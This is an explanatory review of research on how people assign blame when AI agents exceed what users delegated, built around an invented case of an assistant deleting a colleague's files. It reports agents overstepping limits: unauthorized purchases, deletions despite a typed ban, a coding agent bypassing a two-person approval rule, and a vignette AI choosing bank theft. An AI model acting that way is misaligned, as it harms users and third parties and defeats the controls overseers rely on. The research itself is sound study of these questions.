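# How People Divide Blame Between Users and AI Agents That Overstep

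## What counts as a boundary violation, and what researchers measure as blame

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal set by a user. It may edit files, send messages, write software or buy things, often in many steps and without checking back at each one. Users describe tasks loosely and leave the agent to fill in the rest. Sometimes the agent does more than the user wanted, such as buying an item when the user wanted only its price, or deleting files when the user wanted them organized. Psychologists, legal scholars and researchers in human-computer interaction have begun to study whom ordinary people blame when that happens. The two main questions are whether people excuse the agent when the instruction was unclear, and whether they blame the user for giving it broad permissions.

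Both answers depend on what exactly the agent did wrong, and on what a study asked its participants about it.

### Going beyond the task

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how dealings between people and agents break down, defines a boundary violation as an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task. An agent can therefore violate a boundary by opening a file it has full permission to access, if the user didn't know it could. For this reason, Wang and colleagues folded into this category one they had at first kept separate, for users who couldn't tell what an agent was able to reach.

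An agent can violate a boundary without making a mistake in the ordinary sense. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen, and the purchase went through without error. *Assistant or Actor* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, uses the term "delegation regret" for cases where users accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without explicit authorization. Of the study's 20 participants, 15 asked for better previews before the agent acted, a request that greater accuracy would not have met.

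Wang and colleagues studied such failures using two public catalogues of reported AI harms and controversies, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records with an "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then read the underlying news reports and excluded 255 records. In 135 the system was not an agent by their definition, in 52 nothing had gone wrong, and in 68 the harm arose somewhere other than between the agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents, from 2016 to 2026.

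The team sorted these incidents into twelve kinds of failure, and a single incident could fall under several. Boundary violation was the most common, with 261 incidents. Two coders independently coded a fifth of the corpus and agreed closely on which incidents were boundary violations (Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Of the 261 cases, Wang and colleagues placed 170 at low autonomy, where the user takes part at every step, and 91 at high autonomy, where the agent leads and the user delegates, approves or watches. The low-autonomy group contains many cases that most people wouldn't describe as an agent taking over a task, such as a photo tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The 91 high-autonomy cases are a closer match for agents that buy, delete and send things.

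These figures can't give a failure rate, because the catalogues record only failures that somebody noticed and made public, and nobody knows how many tasks agents finished without incident in the same years. Wang and colleagues warn that the public record probably leans towards severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that failures which companies catch internally rarely reach it. When they checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the corpus, which suggests that roughly 230 incidents are missing. All 23 fitted the existing twelve categories, so the list of categories seems more reliable than the totals. Boundary violations make up about 38 per cent of incidents at both low and high autonomy, but this doesn't show whether autonomy makes them more likely, because the high-autonomy cases come mostly from recent years,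 with different products and different reporters.

Public complaints about agents' failures are a poor guide to how many users have experienced them, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found 4,367 posts describing failed delegation among 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and drew up 23 categories of failure. They then showed short scenarios of these failures to 73 experienced users and asked whether each had happened to them. How often Reddit users reported a failure was essentially unrelated to how many of the surveyed users had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, so the ranking by experience is rough, but a close match would probably still have been visible.

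### One folder, four versions

An invented case illustrates the differences. Ruth manages productions at a small theatre and uses an AI assistant on the theatre's shared drive. She gives it a job in the shared folder, and by the end forty files are gone, including lighting plans that her colleague Tomasz had stored nowhere else. Ruth is the user, the assistant is the agent, and Tomasz is the victim. The deployer is the company that offers the assistant to users, and the developer is the company that built the underlying model.

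Everything up to the loss can vary:

| Version | What Ruth told the assistant | What the assistant could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Unclear request | Tidy up the shared folder | Move and delete files in that folder | It took old files for clutter and deleted them |
| (b) Clear request, broad access | Sort the files in the shared folder into one subfolder per year | Move and delete anything on the theatre's whole drive | It took some files for duplicates and deleted them |
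| (c) Deletion forbidden | Tidy up the shared folder, but delete nothing | Move and delete files in that folder | It deleted files anyway |
| (d) Deletion approved | Tidy up the shared folder | Move files freely, delete only with approval | It asked to delete forty files, and Ruth clicked "approve" without opening the list |

The second column holds the instruction and the third holds the permission. The two are easy to confuse because both feel like telling the assistant what it may do. An instruction is something the agent has to interpret, while a permission is a setting in the surrounding software that applies regardless of that interpretation. Wang and colleagues describe a ban typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against its other requests and may not follow. Ruth's ban in version (c) would have been reliable only if somebody had also switched deletion off. So even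 in version (c), which looks like the clearest case against the agent, one can still ask why the agent was able to delete anything, and whether Ruth or the deployer controlled that setting.

An agent can also receive permissions unintentionally. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon that inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes. The reverse of version (c) is just as possible. In version (b), Ruth's words are precise but the settings are recklessly broad, since moving files into subfolders never required permission to delete them, let alone to delete files across the whole drive.

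Mittal and colleagues' categories distinguish the versions in much the same way. Their 6,623 reported failures include 498 instances of acting outside the task, 276 of taking a consequential step without asking, and 863 of breaking an explicit instruction. Version (a) is mostly a failure to ask. In version (b) the assistant also steps outside a task that Ruth had defined. Version (c) is a broken instruction, and Wang and colleagues would probably also classify it as "insufficient control", since the user's limit did not hold.

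Version (d) is an awkward case because the assistant asked and Ruth said yes. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, this is a violation only if she didn't understand what she was approving, which is hard to argue when the prompt announced forty deletions. It belongs with the other versions because a click of approval is the strongest evidence a company could hold against its user, and because it may show less understanding than it appears to.

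### How a vignette experiment works

Much of the evidence about blame comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write a short story, create versions that differ in one detail, and randomly assign each reader to one version. The groups should then be alike in everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the changed detail. If readers of version (c) blamed Ruth less than readers of version (a) did, the ban would be the reason.

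*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) is a typical example. Participants read that an AI system had stolen millions from accounts at a fictional bank. In one version, a user called Henry Brown ordered it to raise money by breaking into those accounts. In another, he asked only for money, quickly, and the system chose theft on its own. Each participant then scored every party from 0 to 100 on several separate questions and briefly explained the scores.

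It is hard to change only one detail between versions. The version with the explicit order also calls Brown "a malicious user", while the vague version calls him "a user". Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the word "malicious". Similarly, describing Ruth as careless in version (b) would give participants the judgment they are being asked to make.

Vignette studies have limits that careful wording can't remove. Readers know for certain what the user typed and what the system did, while the parties to a real dispute often disagree about both. Readers have also lost nothing, and they are judging a stranger rather than themselves after clicking "approve". But vignettes can show that a particular fact changes people's judgment, which a collection of incidents can't.

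### Five questions that sound like one

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and studies differ in which of them they ask.

Blame is a judgment that a party deserves moral criticism, while causal responsibility is a judgment of how much its conduct contributed to the outcome. In Carro and Lagnado's story with the explicit order, readers rated Brown 82 and the AI 62 as causes of the loss. For blame, they rated Brown 87 and the AI 47, a gap twice as wide. Readers also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party, giving 24 without Brown and 22 without the AI. They thought both parties about equally necessary to the theft but Brown far more blameworthy, a difference that questions about causes alone would mostly have missed.

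Studies measure foreseeability, or whether a party could have seen the harm coming, in different ways. Carro and Lagnado ask participants to score it for each party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which puts participants in the position of jurors, defines it as what reasonable observers could foresee about that kind of action, regardless of what the party knew. The difference matters in version (b), because Ruth may honestly never have imagined that a sorting job could end in deletions, while an observer who knows she gave the agent access to the whole drive might say she should have.

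Nguyen and colleagues ask participants for a fourth measure, the percentage of legal fault that belongs to each party, with the shares adding up to 100. They first train participants to count an action as fault only if a reasonably careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and repeating it in slightly different circumstances would foreseeably lead to similar harm. Their example is a surgeon who doesn't wash his hands and whose patient dies of an infection.

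Ruth's conduct in version (a) easily passes the middle test, since the plans would still exist without her request. It probably doesn't count as careless under the test of care, because people ask colleagues to tidy folders every day. In version (b), people would argue over the test of care. The middle test is also less certain there, because the assistant needed access to the folder containing the files anyway, and the damage came from its permission to delete.

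The fifth question is about liability, a legal duty to pay for the harm. People can think a company should pay without thinking it behaved badly. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) shows how much the wording matters. It reports two experiments, with 200 people each, about bail decisions by human or AI advisers and decision-makers. The experiments split "responsibility" into eight notions, with a statement for each. One statement was that the agent "should be blamed" for a violation of the defendant's rights, another that it should compensate those harmed, and another that protecting the defendant was its task. Cause, blame, praise and liability formed one cluster in the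 answers, and task, authority, skill and obligation formed the other. Participants treated AI and human agents alike on the first cluster but assigned much less of the second to the AI. A survey that asked about "responsibility" without saying which kind could have found either result.

Which parties researchers ask about matters as much as what they ask. Carro and Lagnado ask about the user and the AI, and in one study the developer, but never about the bank. Nguyen and colleagues ask about the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system, but not the developer. They note that the deployer and developer may be different firms, as when Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model, but they expect two corporations to settle the split by contract. So "the company" means the developer in Carro and Lagnado's study and the deployer in Nguyen and colleagues'. Tomasz, who kept no second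 copy of his plans, could be assigned fault in Nguyen and colleagues' design but not in Carro and Lagnado's.

### Ratings and shares

The most common mistake in comparing these studies is to treat their blame scores as if they were on the same scale. Some researchers ask participants to rate each party separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings need not add up to 100. Others ask participants to divide 100 points among the parties. The same opinion can produce very different scores in the two formats.

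Suppose two people read version (a), and suppose that each turns ratings into shares by keeping the proportions. All the numbers here are invented:

| | User | Agent | Deployer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiving reader, ratings | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Forgiving reader, shares | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Angry reader, ratings | 80 | 80 | 40 | 200 |
| Angry reader, shares | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

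A reader who thinks the incident was largely an accident and one who wants severe punishment can assign the same shares of blame. If an unclear instruction made people milder towards everybody, the change would appear in ratings of blame but not in shares.

Shares of blame also change when the list of parties changes. Suppose a third reader rates Ruth 40 and the assistant 60. If the form lists only those two, their shares are 40% and 60%. If the form also lists the deployer, and the reader rates it 100 because they consider it thoroughly at fault, the shares become 20% for Ruth, 30% for the assistant and 50% for the deployer. Ruth's share has halved, though the reader's opinion of her has not changed. Removing the assistant from the form would then divide its 30% between Ruth and the deployer.

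Real ratings show much the same pattern. When Carro and Lagnado's readers judged the explicit order to rob the bank, they gave the user an average blame rating of 87 and the AI 47, a total of 134. A separate group read a version in which the developer had released the system despite knowing that it could help attack banks. They gave the user 88, the AI 49 and the developer 78, a total of 215. The user's rating barely changed, but if the ratings were converted into shares, the user's share of the blame would fall from 65 per cent to 41 per cent.

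Nordbye and Teigen (2014), in *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship*, summarise earlier research in which ratings of two actors tended to add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that people sometimes think in shares without being told to. With more than two actors, the pattern did not hold unless researchers told people to distribute a fixed number of points. Carro and Lagnado's totals exceed 100 even with two parties, so the pattern may not apply to a user and an AI agent. Alternatively, people may assign more total blame for a bank robbery than for the earlier cases.

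The better format depends on the question. A court that divides a loss needs shares with a fixed total. If replacing the lighting plans costs $10,000 and a jury puts 10 per cent of the fault on Tomasz, then under the simplest American rule he recovers $9,000, and others must owe him that full amount. Separate ratings are better evidence of whether people excuse the agent when the instruction was unclear. That question concerns only their opinion of the agent, and the agent's share can fall merely because another party was added to the list.

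## Theories of blame and what they predict for users and agents

Two psychological theories differ on how people come to blame someone for a bad event. In the path model, people look for certain facts in a fairly set order. In the culpable control model, feelings play a larger role, and people often sense early who is at fault and then interpret the evidence to fit. Psychologists developed both theories for human wrongdoers, so how well they apply to Ruth's assistant depends partly on how much like a person readers think it is.

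### The path model

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, separate blaming a person from judging that something is bad or wrong. People can call an act wrong without explaining why, but anyone who blames somebody has to give grounds, and others can check those grounds. The path model sets out what the grounds are:

1. The observer notices an event that breaks a norm, such as the loss of Tomasz's plans.
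2. The observer decides whether an agent caused it. If a flood destroyed the theatre's server, people may be upset, but they have nobody to blame. The agent must also be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people don't blame infants.
3. The observer decides whether the agent brought the event about intentionally.
4. If it was intentional, the agent's reasons matter. Self-defence lowers blame and selfishness raises it. If it was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, meaning that it could have foreseen the event and stopped it. Blame requires both.

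Malle and colleagues leave "responsibility" out of the model because the word is so ambiguous, a problem that Lima and colleagues' results later confirmed.

In the folder case, blame depends largely on whether the observer is judging the deletion or the loss of the plans. The assistant deleted the files on purpose, but it didn't set out to destroy the only copies of the plans. Someone judging the deletion will look at the assistant's reasons. Tidying is a decent reason in version (a) and a poor one in version (c), where Ruth had ruled deletion out. Someone judging the loss will consider whether the assistant should have asked first, and whether it could have. On this view, an unclear instruction only partly excuses the assistant, because it makes deletion a reasonable guess but also makes the need to ask more obvious.

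Ruth never intended the loss, so in every version her blame depends on whether she had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. She may be obliged to look after a colleague's files. In version (a) she had little reason to foresee deletions, in version (b) a narrower setting would have prevented them, and in version (c) she had already taken a precaution. Malle and colleagues also expect blame to rise when an unintended harm recurs after a complaint, because the person should have learned from the first time. If the assistant had deleted files the month before, Ruth's casual request in version (a) would look much worse.

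The model also covers blame for someone else's actions. People blame a dog's owner when the dog bites a child, because the owner could have used a leash and had a duty to. Parents answer for young children for the same reasons, but not for what their adult children do at work. A permission setting resembles a leash. People who think the assistant, like a dog, can't understand norms will look for whoever could have tightened that setting, which might be Ruth or the deployer.

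Malle and colleagues' evidence is strongest on the order in which people seek information when judging blame. In one experiment, participants read about a bad event and could ask any question. They mostly asked about causes first, then about intentions, and then, for intentional acts, about reasons. In another, participants had two seconds to accept or refuse each kind of information, and their choices followed the same order. But the evidence on obligation is thin, as Malle and colleagues acknowledge, because most studies describe people who plainly had an obligation. That is a serious gap here because people would dispute whether an ordinary user ought to check an assistant's permissions. Nguyen and colleagues have since tested the model on mock jurors judging harms that involved AI.

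### Culpable control

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, bases blame on how much control a person seems to have had, and divides control into three kinds, each a matter of degree. Volitional behaviour control links mind to behaviour, and depends on whether the person acted freely and on purpose. Causal control links behaviour to consequences, and depends on how far the act itself, rather than other forces, produced the harm. Volitional outcome control links mind to consequences, and depends on whether the person wanted or foresaw the harm, or should have foreseen it. Ruth has a lot of volitional behaviour control, since nobody forced her to use the assistant. She has less causal control, because the assistant's choices came between her request and the loss, and little volitional outcome control.

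Alicke also describes process control, which bears directly on permissions. People can blame somebody for having given up control. If someone locks himself out while an appliance is running and it starts a fire, he can't get in to stop it, but he is responsible for the locked door. Alicke cites a rule from the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, under which people who recklessly put themselves where threats were likely can't plead that threats forced them to act. Likewise, Ruth couldn't stop the deletions in version (b) once they had begun, but she had given the assistant the power to make them.

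So far the two theories differ mainly in vocabulary, but they disagree about the role of feelings. Alicke argues that people react immediately to an event and those involved, and that a negative reaction leads to what he calls blame validation. In this state, they require less evidence before blaming, exaggerate how much control the disliked person had, and look for facts that support their view. An earlier experiment in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) described a driver who had an accident while speeding home. Participants named the driver as the primary cause more often when he was hurrying to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary gift for his parents.

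Malle and colleagues reply that the motive may have been informative. People might reasonably suppose that a man hiding cocaine drives faster and pays less attention, and the experiment didn't measure whether participants made that inference. They also point to four of their own studies in which participants judged someone and then received new information. Participants lowered their blame after learning mitigating facts as readily as they raised it after learning aggravating ones. If they had wanted to blame, they should have resisted lowering it.

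Other results are harder to explain as careful inference. In a 1994 experiment that Alicke describes, a homeowner shot a man he took for a burglar. When the dead man turned out to be the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter, participants gave more causal weight to the homeowner's bad mood and the two beers he had drunk than when the man turned out to be a violent criminal. Those causal ratings didn't account for the difference in blame, so they look like justifications that participants added afterwards. Malle and colleagues reply that, in related studies with a control group, learning that the victim was innocent barely raised blame above the level for an undescribed victim, while learning that he was a criminal lowered it. That counts against a general urge to blame, though sympathy could still affect people's judgments.

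In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a response to the path model, Spellman proposes that judgments of cause and blame may repeatedly influence each other. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, and it matters when people judging an AI incident already have opinions about AI companies or about people who let software do their work. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that victim blaming may be an exception to standard models like the path model. Alicke expects people who are uncomfortable with a victim's suffering to seize on weak evidence that he could have avoided it. In Tomasz's case, they could use a missing backup as that evidence.

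### Who comes last in the chain

Both theories require a judgment about causes, and the order of events itself affects that judgment. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) described two employees, Alice and Zoe, whose company computer sent out an empty email whenever two people were logged in at once. Neither knew this. When both logged in at the same moment, 81.5 per cent of participants said both had caused the email. When Alice logged in first and Zoe did the same half an hour later, only 42.5 per cent said so, and 40 per cent named Zoe alone. With the order reversed, 47.7 per cent named Alice.

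This preference almost disappeared when only the earlier person had broken a rule. In that version, the company let Zoe log in only in the afternoons, so that somebody would always be free to answer the phone, but she logged in first thing in the morning. The rule had nothing to do with emails, yet breaking it changed whom people picked as the cause.

Alice and Zoe acted independently, whereas Ruth's request prompted the assistant to act. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, studied a closer case, in which Adam gives Ben detailed instructions for attacking a woman, and she dies. Their 90 participants assigned Ben 58 per cent of the causation and 54 per cent of the blame, and Adam the rest. American and British law generally treats the person who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the killer, so the participants put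 more of the blame on the killer than the law does. In later studies, intention mattered more than closeness to the death, and participants blamed the attacker less when the instigator's intention was strong.

Neither experiment settles whether an assistant counts as a "later actor". The legal theorists Hart and Honoré illustrated the relevant distinction with a lit cigarette thrown into a bush. If a second person then pours petrol on the flames, people trace the fire to the petrol, but if the wind spreads the flames, they trace it to the cigarette. Experiments have supported the idea that people prefer a voluntary human act to a physical event as the explanation. These include the experiments in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) and its follow-up, *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010).

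An AI agent could count as something like wind that spreads a fire, or as a second person who pours petrol on it. In Carro and Lagnado's bank story, readers judged the user to be more of a cause than the AI when he had ordered the break-in. Cheung and colleagues found the reverse with two humans. Carro and Lagnado suggest that the results differ because a human can refuse an order, while readers may have seen the AI as a tool under the user's control. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose theft, readers judged the AI to be more of a cause. Readers seem to treat the same system like the wind when it follows an order and like a second person when it chooses the means.

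### Acting through others

People who want something unpleasant done often get somebody else to do it. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) gave participants a story about a drug company with a barely profitable cancer drug. The company either raised the price steeply or sold the drug to a smaller firm, which raised the price even more. Participants who saw only one version judged the company less harshly when it had sold the drug, even though patients paid more. Participants who saw both versions did not judge it less harshly for selling. In further experiments, the effect shrank when participants had reason to think about the company's motives.

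*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested the same thing with real money. Two players made decisions that affected two others. The first decider could choose an even split, choose one that favoured the deciders at the others' expense, or hand the choice to the second decider. The disadvantaged players could then pay to punish. When the first decider handed over the choice and the second picked the unfair split, most of the punishment fell on the second.

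A delegator therefore escapes blame most easily by handing over a real choice and keeping quiet about what they want. Adam gave Ben exact instructions and kept nearly half the blame. Ruth's request in version (a) resembles the money game because she left the choice of means to the assistant, but nobody would suspect her of wanting the plans gone. Since she has no hidden motive to uncover, her advantage should hold up better under closer thought than the drug company's did. Whether blame shifts as easily to a delegate that can't lose money or feel ashamed has not been tested.

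### What kind of mind the assistant seems to have

Mind perception is the degree to which people see something as having a mind. Psychologists usually divide it into agency, the ability to plan and act, and experience, the ability to feel. An assistant that sorts files and explains its choices may seem high in agency and low in experience, which makes it a plausible target of blame but a poor target of punishment. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which perceiving more mind in an AI led people to blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

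The objection is that the ability to plan isn't enough to make blame fair. In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges accept that many AI systems are agents in the minimal sense that they act on something like beliefs and goals. Toddlers and wild animals do too, and it is an open question whether it makes sense to blame them. Seeing a mind in the assistant may explain why somebody blames it, but it doesn't show that the blame is fair.

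### Gaps, and the human nearest the machine

Philosophers have asked who deserves blame, which is a separate question from whom people actually blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) traces the debate to a 2004 essay by Andreas Matthias, who started from the principle that people are culpable only for what they can control. For example, a driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she had the car checked regularly. Machines that learn after their release behave in ways that their makers and users can't fully predict or control, so in some cases no human is to blame. Blaming the machine makes little sense either, which leaves a responsibility gap.

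Robert Sparrow's 2007 version concerns an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that holding the programmer or commander responsible would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left their care, and that the aircraft can't be punished because it can't suffer. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

The best reply is that someone with limited control can still be responsible. Kneer and Christen note that some philosophers, such as Sven Nyholm, see a commander as supervising an autonomous system, and supervisors are sometimes responsible for what their subordinates do. Alicke's example of the locked-out householder illustrates the same point for users, because lacking control at the moment of harm doesn't excuse someone who could have kept it. The reply is strong in the case of Ruth's assistant, because either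 she or the deployer could have switched deletion off, but it is weaker for harms that no available setting would have prevented.

Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming an AI system can be worthwhile whether or not the system deserves it. They doubt that blame can make such a system suffer, and reject suffering as a goal anyway. But blame also serves to change how its target behaves, and they think it can do this with machines too. In practice, a scolded assistant changes only if it remembers the complaint or its developer acts on it, so blame may do much of this through the developer.

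John Danaher argued in 2016 that people are retributivists, who want somebody to suffer for a wrong. If machines cause harm and nobody is a fitting target for punishment, that desire will go unmet, which he calls a retribution gap. He feared that people would then blame someone who had taken every reasonable care, that manufacturers would steer blame towards the machines, and that frustrated victims would lose trust in the law.

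In a draft of their paper, Kneer and Christen (2023) objected that the evidence for innate retributivism is mixed, and that a theory of punishment doesn't apply neatly to blame. Their more damaging objection is that many experiments, including their own, have found people quite willing to hold machines responsible. People who want a culprit may settle too easily on the machine, and careless humans may then escape blame.

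Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish expects the opposite error, in which people blame the human too much. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected. Many designers, managers and machines share control of such systems, but investigators and journalists still look for a person who made a mistake.

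The person closest to a failure isn't always a scapegoat, because sometimes they did make an avoidable mistake. Each case therefore needs a separate judgment of what the person could realistically have done. Blame fell on the operators in Elish's cases, so those cases show that this can happen but not how often.

### What the theories predict for the folder

The table gives the main target of blame that each theory implies. The theories weren't developed for AI agents that overstep, so these targets are inferred, and some depend on how readers see the assistant. The responsibility gap row is about whom it would be fair to blame, while the other rows are about whom people are likely to blame.

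| Theory | (a) Unclear request | (b) Clear request, broad access | (c) Deletion forbidden | (d) Deletion approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path model | Assistant, for not asking; Ruth a little | Assistant; Ruth too, if tighter settings would have saved the files | Assistant, or the deployer if readers see only a tool | Mostly Ruth |
| Culpable control | Assistant, unless readers disapprove of Ruth | Ruth more than in (a), even for access that played no part | Assistant and deployer | Mostly Ruth |
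| Causal chains | Assistant, as the later actor | Assistant, less so if Ruth's settings broke a norm | Assistant | Ruth, as the last human to choose |
| Indirect agency | Less blame for Ruth, who left the choice open | Less for Ruth, who never asked for deletion | Least for Ruth | No reduction for Ruth |
| Mind perception | Assistant, if it seems able to plan | Same as (a) | Assistant most of all, for seeming to defy her | Little for the assistant, which asked |
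| Responsibility gap | Possible gap | Probably no gap, since somebody chose the settings | Gap only if the deployer couldn't have enforced the ban | No gap, if Ruth could really check |
| Retribution gap | Mild anger, easily misdirected | Anger may settle on Ruth | Strongest anger with no fitting target | Anger settles on Ruth |
| Moral crumple zone | Ruth, unfairly | Ruth, for the settings | Ruth, for trusting a typed ban | Ruth, with her click as proof |
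| **Main disagreement** | **Ruth or the assistant** | **Whether irrelevant carelessness counts** | **Whether Ruth's ban protects her** | **Whether blaming Ruth is fair** |

Version (b) is the clearest test between the two psychological theories, because the assistant's access to the rest of the drive played no part in the loss. On a strict reading of the path model, that extra access shouldn't add to Ruth's blame, since restricting it wouldn't have saved any files. Under the culpable control model, it can add to her blame because it makes her look careless, and Reuter and colleagues' finding about the phone rule is consistent with this. Malle and colleagues could reply that people take one careless setting as a sign of others. An experiment would therefore have to vary only the irrelevant access and ask participants how careful they thought Ruth had been in general.

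In version (c) the psychological theories mostly favour Ruth, while the crumple zone idea suggests that people will fault her for typing a ban when a setting was available. Her blame would depend largely on whether readers knew that the assistant could ignore a typed ban. Readers who assume that software does what its user types would think Ruth had done all she could, but those who know it may not might expect her to have switched deletion off.

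## Experiments that vary what the user told the agent

The theories disagree about how Ruth's choice of words should affect her blame. A vignette experiment can test this directly by changing the words. Carro and Lagnado seem to be the only researchers who have done this with an AI agent. Their five studies all use the theft from a fictional bank. The participants were British and American adults whose first language was English, with 50 in the first study and about 160 in each of the others. They scored each party separately from 0 to 100.

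### An order, an open goal and no request

In the first study, all participants read the version in which Henry Brown asks the AI only to "generate money quickly". The AI considers various options and decides that hacking the bank is best. Participants were told explicitly that Brown didn't ask for a crime. They rated the AI higher than Brown on blame (78 against 45), causation (80 against 42) and ability to foresee the loss (68 against 38). Of their written explanations, 26 per cent referred to intention or foresight, 20 per cent to autonomy and 18 per cent to a broken norm.

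The second study compared this open goal with an order to break into the bank's accounts and with a version in which Brown asks for nothing. In that version, he only tells the AI about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, and the AI infers that money would increase its influence and steals the money on its own initiative. The other two versions also mention the campaign, so that Brown has the same motive in all three.

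| How the theft came about | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Foreseeability: user | Foreseeability: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 | 81 | 52 |
| User set an open goal, AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 | 42 | 69 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 | 41 | 69 |

Brown's blame was 37 points lower with the open goal than with the order, and the AI's was 27 points higher. Both differences are far larger than chance would produce, although part of Brown's may come from the word "malicious" in the version with the order. Blame mostly moved from Brown to the AI. The two scores didn't have to add up to a fixed total, but their sum changed little, from about 134 with the order to 124 with the open goal and 123 when the AI chose everything, and differences that small could be chance.

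Carro and Lagnado expected blame to keep shifting as the AI gained more autonomy, but the last two rows of the table are nearly identical. With just over 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of up to about 13 points in Brown's blame. Still, Brown scored 49 even when he asked for nothing, so it is hard to attribute the 50 in the row above to his vague instruction. Part of the blame may come from the story's framing, since both versions mention "legal proceedings" at which Brown explains himself, and some participants may have taken him for a defendant.

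Participants also disagreed widely about Brown's blame under the open goal, which averaged 50. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 31. It would have been about 29 if answers had been spread evenly across the whole scale. Many people must therefore have blamed Brown very little, and many others a great deal.

Participants thought the AI was better able to foresee the loss when it had come up with the idea for the hack than when it was following an order, even though it carried out the same hack in every version and found the bank's security flaws itself in the version with the order. They may have assumed that a system that plans a crime understands more than one that follows an order. Or they may have blamed the AI first and then adjusted their view of what it knew, as the culpable control model would predict. Since the same people rated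 both blame and foreseeability, the study can't separate these explanations.

### When a person does the hacking

In the third study, the roles were swapped: an AI made the request and Brown did the hacking. The AI either told him to break into the accounts or asked only that he get money quickly, leaving the decision to steal to him. The table shows these results beside the matching ones from the second study.

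| Request | Who made it | Who did the hacking | Blame for making the request | Blame for the hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Brown | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Hack the bank | AI | Brown | 57 | 87 |
| Make money quickly | Brown | AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money quickly | AI | Brown | 26 | 94 |

Following an order excused the AI much more than it excused a person. An AI that hacked the bank on command scored 47, while a person who did so scored 87. Carro and Lagnado think participants saw the AI as having less freedom to refuse. When the hacker had also made the decision to hack, the gap shrank from 40 points to 20, with the person scoring 94 and the AI 74.

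The two rows with the vague request are more relevant to Ruth. Participants blamed Brown about twice as much as the AI for the same words, 50 against 26. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can devise a crime without prompting, so an AI's prompt explains little about what the human did, whereas an AI needs somebody to start it. If that is right, users carry some blame for starting the system, whatever they said to it. This would also explain why Brown's blame score was 49 when he only talked about his plans.

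These comparisons are weaker than those within the second study because the people who read the swapped stories were recruited separately and were about seven years older on average. One swapped story also calls the AI "rogue". These differences probably can't explain a gap of 40 points, but they might explain one of 10.

Neither study shows how people judge a human employer whose human assistant goes too far. Cheung and colleagues come closer in a later experiment that uses their story of Adam and Ben. In some versions, Adam tells Ben only to "rough up" a woman, and Ben kills her, either by accident or on purpose. When Adam had asked only for a beating, 72.7 per cent of participants gave Ben the maximum score for blame and 45.5 per cent gave it to Adam. When Adam had asked for a killing, the two received about the same scores. Participants therefore blamed Adam somewhat less, relative to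 Ben, when his instruction was narrower.

Nearly half still blamed Adam completely, which is understandable, since a beating is itself a serious crime and can foreseeably cause death. Whether Ben meant to exceed his instructions made no detectable difference among these 136 people. In a follow-up with 384 people, judgments of the two men differed more when Ben intended the death. So between two humans, deliberate overstepping does seem to shift blame modestly towards the one who overstepped.

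### A developer who skipped the tests

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In the version with the order, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the open-goal version, the developer hadn't tested enough, and experts said it could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. The paper's main text mistakenly repeats the fifth study's results paragraph for this study, so the appendix tables are the better guide to participants' answers.

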